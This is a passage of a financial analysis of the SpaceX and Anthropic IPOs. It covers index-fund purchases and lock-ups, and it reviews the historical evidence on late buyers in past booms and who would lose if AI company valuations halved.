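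Research suggests that an effect that large would now be unusual. In *The Disappearing Index Effect*, the economists Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found that shares joining the S&P 500 in the 1990s rose by an average of more than 7% relative to the market around the time they joined. In the 2010s the average rise was less than 1%, even though index funds had grown much larger.

Greenwood and Sammon consider several explanations. More of the companies joining the S&P 500 now come from S&P's index of medium-sized companies, so funds that track that index sell the shares while S&P 500 funds buy them. Traders have also become better at predicting which companies will join, and more investors are ready to sell to the funds when a company does.

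Only some of this research applies to SpaceX and Anthropic. Neither company's shares were leaving another index, so no fund had to sell them for that reason, and most existing holders were still under a lock-up when SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100. Both conditions could make the price rise larger than in the research. But traders could work out SpaceX's entry date on the day it listed, and some probably bought early to sell to the funds. That would spread the price rise over the preceding weeks, so a study of the days around entry could miss part of what savers paid. Early buying may also have contributed to the sharp rise in Anthropic's shares before Nasdaq's announcement, but other news may explain it just as well.

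The $500 million estimate therefore probably overstates the effect of forced buying alone in July. Savers could eventually lose more than that if SpaceX was badly overpriced, because the funds also have to buy more shares later.

### Larger purchases when lock-ups end

Nasdaq updates each company's float every quarter. While the float is below a third of the listed shares, the company's index weight rises in proportion to it. When early holders become free to sell, the float grows and index funds have to buy more.

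SpaceX's August release was scheduled to more than quadruple the number of shares that could trade. If Nasdaq counted all the tradable shares as float and the cap still applied, the funds had to hold more than four times as many SpaceX shares after the September review as they had bought in July. In that case, they made most of their purchases after the insiders' first large chance to sell.

The same could happen with Anthropic. The number of its shares that can trade could roughly triple after it reports its 2026 results, to about a third of the total. At that level, the cap on its index weight no longer has any effect. If the share price stays the same, Nasdaq-100 funds might then need three times the holding they start with in December. On JPMorgan's estimate, they would buy about $26 billion more. Nasdaq may leave out shares held by insiders and strategic investors even after their lock-up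 ends, which would make the purchases smaller.

These later purchases support the critics' account of late buyers and early holders better than anything that happened on either IPO day. An index fund has to buy even if its managers think employees and venture investors have picked a good time to sell. But it pays the market price, which falls if those sellers drive it down, and it buys from anyone who is selling, including savers who got shares in the IPO.

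### Private assets in 401(k) plans

Retirement accounts come to hold shares in AI companies through index funds only after the companies go public. The Trump administration also wants to make it easier for 401(k) plans to hold private investments, which could include shares in companies such as OpenAI.

US law has never banned private investments from workplace retirement plans. But the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 requires the people who choose a plan's funds to act prudently and solely in the savers' interest, and employees can sue them if they do not. Most employers have preferred cheap funds of listed shares and bonds, which are easier to defend in court.

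In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Labor Department to review its guidance on private equity, property, digital assets and other alternatives in 401(k) plans. Within days the department withdrew a 2021 statement that had warned most employers against private equity. In 2026 it proposed a rule under which the people running a plan would have to consider a fund's expected performance, fees, ease of sale, valuation, benchmark and complexity before choosing it. If they did so thoroughly, courts would be expected to presume that their choice was prudent. The rule would apply to every kind of fund and would not require any plan to offer private assets.

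Supporters of private equity in 401(k) plans point out that traditional pension funds, such as the Ontario teachers' plan that invested in Anthropic, have held it for decades. A 30-year-old with a 401(k) can also wait decades for an investment to pay off. They argue that employers, fearing lawsuits, pick the cheapest fund even when a more expensive one might earn more after fees.

Fees are the main objection. Suppose a target-date fund moves 10% of its money from an index fund charging 0.05% a year to a private fund charging 2.75%, the rate of the ARK Venture Fund. The saver's total annual fee rises by 0.27 percentage points. If both investments earn 7% a year before fees, $100,000 grows over 30 years to about $696,000 instead of $751,000. To make up the difference, the private fund would have to beat the index fund by 2.7 percentage points a year before fees. Research on venture capital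 gives little reason to expect an average fund to do that after adjusting for risk.

Private assets are hard to value and slow to sell, so they are poorly suited to accounts whose owners can usually switch funds on any day. Keeping them to a small part of the fund makes withdrawals easier to meet but limits any benefit.

Opponents of the rule want to keep the threat of lawsuits because it gives employers a reason to bargain over fees. Employers reply that a case can cost them millions even if they win. A former Intel employee sued over retirement funds that had invested partly in hedge funds and private equity. Lower courts dismissed the claim, in part because it did not compare the funds with similar enough alternatives. In January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether employees must make such a comparison. If they can sue without one, employers may stay wary of private assets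 whatever the Labor Department decides.

The possible gain from AI shares depends on how much of a company the fund can buy. Suppose a saver had $100,000 in a target-date fund, with $10,000 of it in private assets, including $500 in Anthropic's February 2026 round. That $500 stake would have been worth about $1,600 at the IPO price. The $1,100 gain would pay the extra fees on the whole $10,000 for about four years.

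## What happened to late buyers in earlier booms

SpaceX and Anthropic have not traded for long enough to show whether people who buy newly listed shares usually do badly, so the evidence comes from half a century of earlier listings. On average, new shares have returned less than the stock market as a whole, and people who bought during a boom have often lost half their money. Founders and early backers profited in some booms, but in others most of the gains went to quicker traders.

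### Returns on thousands of IPOs

Ritter (2025), in *Initial Public Offerings*, followed 9,181 US companies that listed between 1980 and 2023. Over the three years after their first day of trading, their shares returned an average of 19.4%, while the US market returned 39.6%, a shortfall of about 5.4% a year. Investors who received shares at the IPO price also gained from the first-day rise, and their average return was 36.5%, about three percentage points below the market's. Investors who bought after trading began therefore bore most of the underperformance.

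Some of the shortfall arises because many newly listed companies are small and have high share prices relative to their assets. Older companies of that kind did poorly too. Compared with established companies similar in both respects, the new ones lagged by 8.8 points over three years instead of 20.2.

The average conceals a wide spread. Ritter's figures for 8,883 IPOs between 1975 and 2020 divide as follows:

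| Return over three years, from the first close | All companies | Companies with sales of at least $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Lost more than half | 37.5% | 24.5% |
| Lost up to half | 21.6% | 22.6% |
| Gained up to 100% | 24.5% | 32.7% |
| Gained 100% to 500% | 14.6% | 18.7% |
| Gained more than 500% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

A saver who bought shares in one newly listed company at random was more likely than not to lose money. Larger companies were safer: the 835 with at least $1 billion in sales trailed the market by only 1.8 percentage points over three years and did as well as similar established companies. Anthropic and SpaceX also have sales above $1 billion, so the general record of IPOs gives little reason to expect their shares to do poorly.

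The record of booms is more worrying:

| Year of IPO | Companies | Average first-day rise | Average return over the next three years | Compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 to 1998 | 3,616 | 14.8% | 39.7% | 21 points worse |
| 1999 to 2000 | 856 | 64.6% | −53.1% | 32 points worse |
| 2001 to 2010 | 1,010 | 11.6% | 17.1% | 2 points better |
| 2017 to 2018 | 240 | 16.1% | 67.5% | 23 points better |
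| 2020 to 2021 | 476 | 35.4% | −48.8% | 72 points worse |

The two periods with the largest first-day rises had the worst returns afterwards. But people who bought shares on the exchange in companies that listed in 2017 and 2018 beat the market comfortably.

### Internet companies that listed in 1999 and 2000

The internet boom is often dated from August 1995, when Netscape, which made an early web browser, listed at $28 and finished its first day at $58.25. Prices rose fastest near the end. Ofek and Richardson, in *DotCom Mania*, calculated that internet shares returned over 1,000% between early 1998 and February 2000, then lost all of that gain by the end of 2000. The wider Nasdaq index fell nearly 77% from its peak to September 2002, erasing $4.4 trillion in market value, according to *Introduction for Bubbles and Crashes*. Adjusted for inflation, the index did not regain its peak until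 January 2018.

Much of the $4.4 trillion was paper gains that holders had made earlier in the boom. Ritter's figures are a better guide to what late buyers lost. Someone who spread $1,000 evenly across the 856 companies that went public in 1999 and 2000, buying each at its first day's close, would have had about $470 three years later. The same $1,000 in the market as a whole would have shrunk to almost $790.

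Even investors who bought at the IPO price in 1999 and 2000 lost money on average if they kept their shares. Ritter reports average returns from the IPO price with and without those two years, and the difference implies that $1,000 invested at the IPO price became about $620. It would have become about $770 if the size of the first-day jump had been unrelated to later returns. The result was lower because the shares that jumped most on the first day tended to fall most afterwards, so an allocation in a popular IPO was valuable mainly to people who sold quickly.

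Companies backed by venture capital, as most AI start-ups are, did worst. Their shares rose by an average of 81% on the first day and then lost 62% over three years, while other companies' shares rose 39% and then lost 39%.

### Who bought and who sold around March 2000

Ritter's returns do not show who bought the shares. In *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?*, Griffin, Harris and colleagues used Nasdaq's clearing records, which name the brokerage on each side of every trade. They sorted more than 500 brokerages by their type of client, such as institutions, day traders or customers of discount brokers. They also used the quarterly reports in which large institutions disclose their shareholdings. Their sample of software and computer services companies included most of the well-known internet companies.

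The table divides the net purchases they measured, leaving out each company's first quarter on the market.

| Buyer | January 1997 to March 2000, as prices rose more than fivefold | April 2000 to March 2001, as prices fell 73% |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions, by their own choice | $101 billion | $27 billion |
| Individuals, through mutual funds | $31 billion | $11 billion |
| Individuals, directly | $27 billion | $37 billion |
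| Total | $159 billion | $75 billion |

Individuals put more money directly into these shares in the year after the peak than in the three years and three months before it. They probably thought shares that had fallen by a third or a half were bargains. Customers of discount brokers, who trade without an adviser, bought most eagerly as prices fell.

Institutions did sell to individual investors at about the time prices peaked, but only briefly and on a small scale. They began in the second week of March 2000, and by the end of April the main groups of institutions had sold shares equal to 0.87% of the sector's value. They sold so little that they must have borne a large part of the crash themselves. Among large companies generally, the shares that institutions had bought most heavily in the year before the peak also fell further than those individuals had preferred. Many of the institutions'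 losses would still have fallen on savers, through pension plans and funds.

Companies took in more money from selling shares than insiders did. Griffin and colleagues estimate that the supply of these shares grew by $224.5 billion up to March 2000. About $75 billion of that came from IPOs, $41 billion from shares that companies used to pay for takeovers, and $38 billion from sales by insiders, who sold roughly another $13 billion in the following year. Early holders therefore cashed out on a large scale, but IPO buyers' money mostly went to companies, many of which later failed. Some insiders kept their shares too long, including the employees who owed tax on gains they had since lost.

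### Hedge funds and young fund managers

According to the efficient-market hypothesis, skilled investors should have sold overpriced internet shares and pushed their prices down. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, tested this on 53 hedge fund managers, among the most sophisticated investors in the market, and found that the managers had been buying these shares. In March 2000 they had 31% of their US share portfolios in the most expensive Nasdaq companies, which made up only 21% of the market.

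The quarterly reports omit short sales, so the managers could also have been betting against the same shares. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked by comparing the funds' monthly returns with those of technology shares. The funds' returns moved as they would if the funds really did have a lot of money in technology shares.

The managers also timed their sales well. On average, they owned 0.54% of a technology company three months before its shares peaked and 0.40% by the end of the peak quarter, and they kept selling as the price fell. A fund that copied their technology holdings each quarter would have beaten similar shares by 4.5% over the next three months. Three years is a short test, and luck could explain part of that result, but the managers did no better than average with other kinds of shares.

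Betting against the boom was risky even for investors who were right. Julian Robertson's firm, Tiger Management, sold nearly all its technology shares in 1999. As prices kept rising, its investors grew impatient and withdrew about a quarter of the assets of one of its main funds in the last three months of that year. In March 2000, just as the crash began, Robertson announced that he was closing the fund. George Soros's firm instead raised its technology holdings from under 20% of its share portfolio to about 60% in one quarter of 1999. It lost money in the crash but survived.

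Hedge funds can't account for most of what savers lost, because the 53 managers in Brunnermeier and Nagel's study together held only about 0.3% of the US stock market. The study is more useful as evidence about prices. If the best-informed investors would rather own an overpriced share for a few more months than sell it, their presence in the market does not guarantee a fair price for everyone else.

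Other professionals behaved more like amateurs. *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles* (Greenwood and Nagel, 2008) used fund managers' ages as a rough measure of experience. Around the peak, younger managers held more technology shares than older managers of similar funds. The younger managers also bought more as prices rose and sold as prices fell, while the older managers did not. The published version (2009) adds that savers moved large sums into the younger managers' funds before the peak, which means they bought late even with a professional managing their money.

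### Whether the end of lock-ups caused the crash

Ofek and Richardson blame the dot-com crash largely on selling by early holders. Most internet companies had sold only about a fifth of their shares to the public, and short selling was difficult, so optimists set the price. As lock-ups expired at one company after another, early holders became free to sell almost $300 billion of internet shares by the summer of 2000. On this account, their selling overwhelmed demand from the optimists.

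Internet shares did about 9% worse than the internet sector over roughly the four weeks around the end of a lock-up. Field and Hanka's study, which covered all industries, found an average fall of only 1.5% over three days. The number of insiders who sold in a typical month rose from less than one per company to about four. Averages for the 305 companies in this part of Ofek and Richardson's study imply that insiders sold roughly $16 billion of shares in the first seven months after lock-ups ended, only about a twentieth of the shares that became free to trade. The true figure was certainly higher, because sales by venture funds' backers went unreported.

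Schultz (2006), in *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares*, objects that the crash hit all internet companies at once, whether or not their early holders could sell. The 456 companies he studied lost 58% of their value, or almost $700 billion, in the five weeks from 10 March 2000, and those still under a lock-up did worse than those whose lock-up had ended. The number of lock-ups ending on a given day was almost unrelated to the sector's performance that day. Griffin and colleagues also found that most lock-ups ended more than three months from the share's peak, about 40% before it and 29% after.

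Schultz is more convincing on the crash as a whole, but he agrees that the end of a lock-up hurt that company's shares. In his sample, shares lost about 7% relative to the market in the six days ending on the day the lock-up expired. Late buyers who got in just before then therefore usually paid too much, even though early holders' selling did not cause the wider collapse.

Ritter's data since 1980 fit the same pattern only loosely. Over the whole period, newly listed shares kept pace with those of companies of the same size for six months, the usual length of a lock-up, and then fell 5.6 percentage points behind over the next six. But among companies that listed from 2000 on, the larger shortfall came in the first six months. Waiting for the lock-up to end would have helped buyers much more in some periods than in others.

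### China in 2014 and 2015

Between July 2014 and December 2015, Chinese share prices rose 150% and then fell 40%. An, Lou and Shi (2022), in *Wealth redistribution in bubbles and crashes*, could observe directly who gained, because the Shanghai Stock Exchange gave them daily records covering all its investors, in about 40 million accounts. US researchers have to infer this from brokerages' client lists and quarterly reports.

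A 150% rise followed by a 40% fall leaves prices 50% higher than at the start, yet many people lost money. Suppose two investors each start with $1,000 of shares, which are worth $2,500 at the peak. The first then sells everything to the second, who now has $5,000 in shares and has put in $3,500. After the 40% fall, those shares are worth $3,000, so the second investor has lost $500.

| | Value at the end | Value if neither had traded | Effect of trading |
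|---|---|---|---|
| Investor who sold at the top | $2,500 | $1,500 | $1,000 gain |
| Investor who bought at the top | $3,000 | $1,500 plus $2,500 in cash | $1,000 loss |

The buyer has lost $500 of the money they put in, although the market went up. The researchers measured gains and losses from trading in much the same way. The largest 0.5% of household accounts gained about 250 billion yuan (about $40 billion at the time), and the smallest 85% lost about the same amount. For each group, that was about 30% of the value of its shares at the start. In the calmer market of 2012 to 2014, An and colleagues found that the returns of the largest and smallest accounts differed by only 1% to 3%.

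Small investors' poor timing explained nearly half of the wealth transfer, according to Gelonghui's *上一轮大牛市,0.5%的家庭赚了,85%的家庭一共赔了2500亿* ("In the last big bull market, 0.5% of households gained and 85% lost a total of 250 billion"), a Chinese-language account of the research. People who entered the market during the episode supplied 18% of the capital but accounted for 30% of the wealth transferred.

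This is the clearest evidence that a boom can move savings from small investors to rich ones. It is weaker evidence that founders and venture funds gain this way, because the winners were people with large trading accounts, who may have bought their shares only months earlier. China's market is also unusual in that individuals make about 85% of the trades on the Shanghai exchange by value, according to *Understanding Retail Investors*. Where institutions trade more, different people may gain what small investors lose.

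### Mergers with blank-cheque companies

Between 2019 and 2021 many young American companies went public by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC) instead of through an ordinary IPO. A SPAC is a listed shell that raises cash from investors and then looks for a business to merge with. Investors normally pay $10 a share. When the SPAC finds a business, they can keep their shares in the merged company or take back their $10 with interest.

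A SPAC's sponsors, who set it up, receive about a fifth of its shares for almost nothing. Suppose a SPAC sells 10 million shares for $100 million and gives its sponsors another 2.5 million. It then has $8 in cash per share. If investors redeem 7.3 million shares at $10 each, $27 million remains for 5.2 million shares, or about $5.20 per share. The investors who stay paid $10 per share, and the sponsors now own almost half of the remaining shares.

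In *A Sober Look at SPACs* (2022), Michael Klausner, Michael Ohlrogge and Emily Ruan examined 47 SPACs that completed mergers between January 2019 and June 2020. They found that the median SPAC had only $6.67 in cash behind each share at the merger, after some had raised money from new investors. Half of the SPACs refunded investors for at least 73% of their original shares. The investors who took their money back, mostly hedge funds, earned an average of 11.6% a year with almost no risk, partly because they could keep the warrants that came with their shares. Warrants are rights to buy more shares later at a fixed price, and they further dilute the investors who stay.

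The researchers found that share prices fell furthest after mergers with the largest cash shortfalls. They concluded that investors who kept their shares had borne the cost, rather than the businesses going public. Later mergers did even worse. Ritter calculates that shares in the 198 companies that merged in 2021 lost an average of 64% in their first year, while the market fell 10%. By the end of 2023, they had lost an average of 73%.

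Late buyers of SPAC shares lost money to others through the terms of the deal as well as through high prices. SPACs disclosed those terms, but few savers were likely to work out how much cash backed each share. Anthropic and SpaceX listed through ordinary IPOs, where nobody could reclaim the purchase price and leave other holders with the costs. The layered SPVs that sold private shares before those listings are a closer parallel to SPACs.

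### Funds launched after prices have risen

Savers can also buy late through a fund that specialises in a popular industry. Itzhak Ben-David, Francesco Franzoni, Byungwook Kim and Rabih Moussawi studied US exchange-traded funds in *Competition for Attention in the ETF Space* (2023). Firms tended to launch specialised funds when an industry was in the news and its shares had already risen sharply. Over their first five years, these funds lost about 30% relative to investments of similar risk, mostly because the shares were too expensive when the funds opened and only in small part because of high fees.

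A fund can also lose money for most of its investors while reporting a good long-term return. Suppose a fund with $100 million doubles in value in a year. Savers notice and add $900 million, and the next year the fund falls 40%. The fund reports a 20% gain over the two years, but its investors have together lost $340 million.

- An investor who was there from the start has gained 20%.
- All investors together have put in $1 billion and have $660 million left, a loss of 34%.

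The first figure, the time-weighted return, is the one shown in advertisements. The second is close to a money-weighted return, which weights each year's result by how much money was in the fund.

ARK's main fund, the ARK Innovation ETF, followed this pattern on a much larger scale. It returned about 150% in 2020, took in billions of dollars around the peak, and lost roughly three quarters of its value by the end of 2022. A share bought when the fund opened in 2014 had more than doubled in value by the end of 2023. Yet Amy Arnott of Morningstar estimated that the fund had lost its investors $7.1 billion over the previous ten years, because so many had bought late.

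These funds bought their shares from founders and venture funds, but also from savers who had invested in the same companies earlier.

### Britain's railway shares in the 1840s

British railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two thirds of their value by 1850. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (2012), Gareth Campbell and John Turner use lists of people who had signed up for shares in new railways to argue that many investors had money and business experience. They argue that inexperienced people played a much smaller part than in the usual story, in which promoters sold worthless lines to clergymen, widows and other innocents.

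Those lists record who first agreed to buy, but not everyone who bought from them later, so some naive people may have bought near the peak. But the lists show that a boom can ruin investors who were neither poor nor ignorant.

Railway investors could also lose more than they had first paid. A subscriber typically put down about a tenth of a share's price and had to pay the rest as the company called for it during construction. If a saver paid £20 for a £100 share on which the first owner had put down £10, the saver still owed the company £90. If the finished railway's shares were worth £60, the saver had spent £110 and lost £50, two and a half times the original £20. Shares in today's AI companies carry no such debt, but savers who borrow to buy them or bet on them through perpetual futures can face a similar demand for cash.

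### Late buyers of Amazon, Google and Facebook

Some people who bought at the worst moment eventually did very well. The table gives closing prices as newspapers quoted them at the time, not adjusted for later share splits. The one exception is the Facebook purchase, which is at the IPO price.

| Company | Late purchase | Lowest close afterwards | Fall | Back above the purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
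| Amazon | $106.69, December 1999 | $5.97, autumn 2001 | 94% | October 2009 |
| Google | $741.79, November 2007 | $257.44, November 2008 | 65% | September 2012 |
| Facebook | $38, IPO in May 2012 | $17.73, September 2012 | 53% | August 2013 |

A saver who put $1,000 into Amazon at its 1999 peak had $56 left less than two years later and didn't break even until almost ten years after buying. By the end of 2024 the shares were worth about $41,000, compared with less than $7,000 for the same sum in a fund tracking the S&P 500. But few people can hold a stock for a decade through a 94% fall, and anyone who needed the money in 2002 had to sell at a large loss.

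An investor who bought Amazon at its 1997 IPO still had four times their money at the stock's 2001 low. So even among people who bought on the public market, early buyers had gains to absorb the fall that late buyers lacked.

The early holders who sold shares in Facebook's IPO gave the buyers an excellent deal, although for about a year the critics of late listings appeared to be right. Existing holders sold 57% of the shares in the offering, for about $9.2 billion, compared with some 2% at Anthropic. The price halved within four months, and Peter Thiel, Facebook's first major outside investor, sold most of his remaining stake in August 2012 for about $20 a share. In November, the price rose by more than 12% on the day of the largest release of locked-up shares, about 800 million. By the end of 2024, the shares were worth more than 15 times the IPO price.

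These three companies are famous because they succeeded, so they are a poor guide to the odds. Yahoo had the best three-year return in Ritter's data. Its shares more than doubled on their first day in 1996 and then rose nearly 3,600% in three years. They never regained their January 2000 peak, though in late 1999 Yahoo would have seemed at least as safe a choice as Amazon.

### Which patterns repeat

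The most consistent pattern is that savers put in more money after prices have risen, as they did in Griffin's brokerage records, in the young managers' funds, in Shanghai and at ARK. They therefore tend to earn lower returns than the shares or funds they buy. Avoiding this takes no skill at choosing companies. Someone who invests the same amount every month, whatever the news, can't put most of their money in at the peak.

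The sellers vary much more from boom to boom. Internet companies and their insiders sold a great deal, but in Shanghai the winners were large traders. SPAC sponsors and hedge funds profited from terms that most other listings lack. Institutions have sometimes sold at the right time and sometimes bought the shares that fell furthest. So late buyers paid for the exit of early holders in some booms, but in others this was only a small part of what happened.

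Not every boom ends in a crash. Historians write about the booms that ended badly, which makes such endings seem more common than they are. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You avoided this bias in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019) by starting with every US industry whose shares had at least doubled within two years. In 21 of the 40 cases they found since the 1920s, prices fell by 40% or more within the next two years. An investor who sold in every boom would have avoided some terrible losses but missed some large gains.

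### How today's companies differ

Many internet companies had almost no sales when they listed. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and large companies have done much better after listing than small ones. That makes it less likely to disappear, as hundreds of internet companies did. It does not show that the price was right, as a comparison with the valuations of earlier companies makes clear:

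| Company | Value | Revenue in that year | Value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon at its 1999 peak | $37 billion | $1.6 billion | 22 |
| Cisco at its 2000 peak | $555 billion | $18.9 billion | 29 |
| Google at its 2004 IPO | $23 billion | $3.2 billion | 7 |
| Facebook at its 2012 IPO | $104 billion | $5.1 billion | 20 |
| Anthropic at its 2026 IPO | $1.5 trillion | $44 billion, at the pace of its first nine months | 34 |

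Anthropic's ratio will be lower once its fourth quarter is counted, because its revenue has been growing quickly, and fast growth can justify a high price. The most useful comparison is Cisco, which made the equipment that carried internet traffic. Its shares fell by almost 90%, even though it was profitable and its sales had been growing by more than 50% a year. Its business later grew much larger, but its share price did not pass the March 2000 peak until December 2025. A late buyer could therefore be right about both the technology and the company and still wait 25 years for the share price to recover.

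Anthropic's size also makes it harder for later growth to make up for paying too much. To match Amazon's 41-fold rise from its 1999 peak, Anthropic would have to be worth about $60 trillion.

The value of the shares waiting to reach the market is also larger. Anthropic's lock-up agreements cover shares and rights to shares worth about $1.3 trillion at the IPO price, more than four times the total Ofek and Richardson counted for the whole internet sector. The US stock market has also grown more than fourfold since 2000, so the two amounts are similar relative to the size of the market. But in 2000 the early holders of hundreds of companies decided separately to sell, while today a few thousand people at one company hold much of the stock.

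## Who would lose if AI company valuations fell today

If Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI each lost half their value, their combined headline valuation would fall by about $2.6 trillion. By a rough count, only about $115 billion of that would be money investors had paid in the two IPOs and OpenAI's latest rounds. Most of the rest would be paper gains of founders, staff and early investors. But lenders could also lose money because of the fall, and workers could lose their jobs, including workers who own no shares.

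### A 50% fall, group by group

The figures below assume the following:

- Anthropic falls from $121 a share, its close on 3 December, to $60.50. SpaceX falls from about $132 to $66, and OpenAI from $1.25 trillion to $625 billion.
- Investors have kept the shares they bought, and have paid OpenAI all the money they promised in March.
- Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia lose only what their main stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI lose. No other share prices change.

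The exact starting price matters little because Anthropic's shares move so much. 每日经济新闻 reported that they reached a record $124.17 on 4 December and had fallen 7.8% from that peak by 9:47 a.m.

| Group | Kind of loss | Size | Against the group's wealth | Chance to sell first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | Paper | About $14.5 billion each | Nearly half | Little, with some shares locked up until November 2027 |
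| Anthropic's first investors | Paper | Half the stake, leaving 233 times its cost | Small for those with many other investments | In stages as the lock-up ends |
| Staff with unvested RSUs | Expected pay | $500,000 for each $1 million promised | Often a large part | None until the shares vest |
| Anthropic's May 2026 investors | Paper | Half the stake, leaving 3% more than its cost | Small for large funds | In stages as the lock-up ends |
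| OpenAI's March 2026 investors | Partly money paid in | $33 billion below cost, or 27% | Small for large companies, more for individuals | Only with OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic's IPO buyers | Mostly paper for now, then money paid in | $25 billion below cost, or 27% | Depends on how much they bought | Any trading day |
| SpaceX's IPO buyers | Money paid in | $44 billion, or 51% | Depends on how much they bought | Any trading day |
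| Savers in a total-market index fund | Some of each | About $1,000 per $100,000 | 1% of the fund | Can sell the fund, but not one company in it |
| Shareholders of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia | Mostly paper | About $450 billion | A few percent of the companies' value | Any trading day |
| Pension funds | Some of each | About 1% of their US shares | Under 1% of all assets | Listed shares quickly, private ones slowly |
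| Lenders to data centres | None at first, then money lent | Whatever borrowers fail to repay | Depends on how much they lent | Bonds easily, private loans seldom |

People who paid $58.90 in Anthropic's private round in May would still be slightly ahead at $60.50. Those who bought at the first trade on the exchange, six months later, would be down 46%. SpaceX's late private investors would do worse than Anthropic's, since anyone who bought at $84.20 in December 2025 would be down 22%.

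Most savers' losses would depend on how much they had put into these shares. Someone with $50,000 in savings who spent $2,500 in each IPO would be down about $1,950 on what they paid, or 4% of their savings. An engineer with 94% of their wealth in one company's shares would lose 47% of that wealth. Unvested RSUs are different because the engineer has not yet earned them. An Anthropic employee granted RSUs at February's price of $25.91 would still get 2.3 times the value originally promised.

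Charities would bear part of the founders' losses, receiving about $80 billion less if the founders kept their pledges to give away 80% of their shares.

Of the $1,000 that a saver in a total-market fund would lose, about $400 would come directly from SpaceX and Anthropic and the rest from the four large technology companies. A saver in an S&P 500 fund would lose about $700, all of it through those four. Pension funds hold similar shares, but a fund that promises fixed benefits can't simply pass the loss on to its members. Employers or taxpayers may have to make up a lasting shortfall.

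Amazon would lose about $160 billion on its Anthropic stake and Alphabet about $146 billion. Both would still have far more than they had invested. Microsoft would lose around $125 billion on OpenAI if it owns a fifth of the company, and Nvidia about $23 billion on Anthropic.

Some savers would lose money much faster because they own leveraged exchange-traded funds, which multiply each day's rise or fall. A fund that doubles the daily return holds $200 of shares for every $100 of its investors' money. If the shares drop 10%, the investors have $80 left and the fund has $180 of shares, so it must sell $20 of them to return to twice its investors' money. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) put such funds at around $200 billion in the United States, held mainly by retail investors. Ordinary funds are far larger, at $15 trillion, but the leveraged funds' forced selling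 can make a fall steeper.

As with Larch, late buyers would lose more if early holders sold to them before the fall. Anthropic's early holders have 3.3 billion shares due for release by the time it reports its 2026 results. If they sold them all at $121 each and the price then halved, the new owners would lose about $200 billion, eight times what the IPO buyers would lose in a fall today.

### OpenAI's falling price before any listing

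A company's valuation can fall while it is still private. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was holding out for a listing at $1 trillion. News of the possible delay hurt shares in banks and in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI. By September, investors in a private round were offering a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026).

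In October, OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, while still hoping to raise about $30 billion, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026). A week later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target to about $20 billion. The funding round was still open on 1 December, when EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's stock market listing had slipped from 2026 to the first half of 2027.

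Demand seems to have been weak among the people who would normally buy. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, cites a Financial Times report about a financial adviser who had found no interested clients among the wealthy. The adviser described "lots of arm twisting" to get existing investors to take part. The newspaper reported that about $11 billion was secured in a first close, less than the $15 billion CNBC had reported in November. The two outlets may have counted promises differently.

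OpenAI's asking price fell by at least 11%, but the March investors would lose part of what they invested only if the valuation fell below $852 billion.

Large companies hold, or will hold, most of the preferred stock from OpenAI's March round. Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30 billion each. Banks also sold about $3 billion of the stock to individual customers, the first time OpenAI had raised money that way. If valuations fell 50%, those customers' shares would be worth about $800 million less than they paid. Their liquidation preference would help only if OpenAI were sold or wound up. If OpenAI listed later, they would also have to wait longer before they could easily sell.

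### Why spending commitments deepen a fall

A company that has committed to buying a fixed amount of computing power cannot cut that spending when sales disappoint. Suppose Larch, a hypothetical AI company, has annual revenue of $200 million and has committed to spending $120 million a year on computing. If its revenue falls by 30%, to $140 million, it will have $20 million left for everything else, down from $80 million.

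| Per year | Before the fall | If Larch can cut computing by 30% | If computing costs are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $200 million | $140 million | $140 million |
| Computing | $120 million | $84 million | $120 million |
| Other costs | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Profit or loss | $40 million profit | $16 million profit | $20 million loss |

Larch might sell new shares to cover the loss. It would have to issue about 67,000 at $300 a share and twice as many at $150, so the lower price would leave existing shareholders with a smaller percentage of the company. If investors refused to buy, Larch might be unable to pay its suppliers.

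In a securities filing on 2 November, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about twenty times its yearly revenue at the pace of the first nine months of 2026. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would be almost $90 billion a year, twice that revenue. The roughly $118 billion Anthropic raised in November would cover more than a year of such payments. Its sales have been growing so quickly that it may well be able to afford the rest, but that depends on sales continuing to grow.

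A lower share price would not change what Anthropic owes or what its customers pay, but bad news about demand for AI could reduce its revenue and share price together. Sunil (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares fall below $83 IPO price as AI stock selloff deepens* that analysts at Canaccord Genuity, an investment bank, called the risks "unusually large", particularly those from infrastructure commitments, but still thought the shares a good investment. Another analyst told Sunil that a slowdown in building data centres would hurt Anthropic's revenue, so cutting that spending would not fully solve the problem.

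Several of the companies expecting this money also own part of Anthropic or compete with it:

- **Amazon.** Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.
- **Microsoft.** *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a $30 billion commitment to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.
- **SpaceX.** Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to use its AI supercomputers.
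- **Google and Broadcom.** Anthropic has agreed to buy several gigawatts of computing capacity from them.

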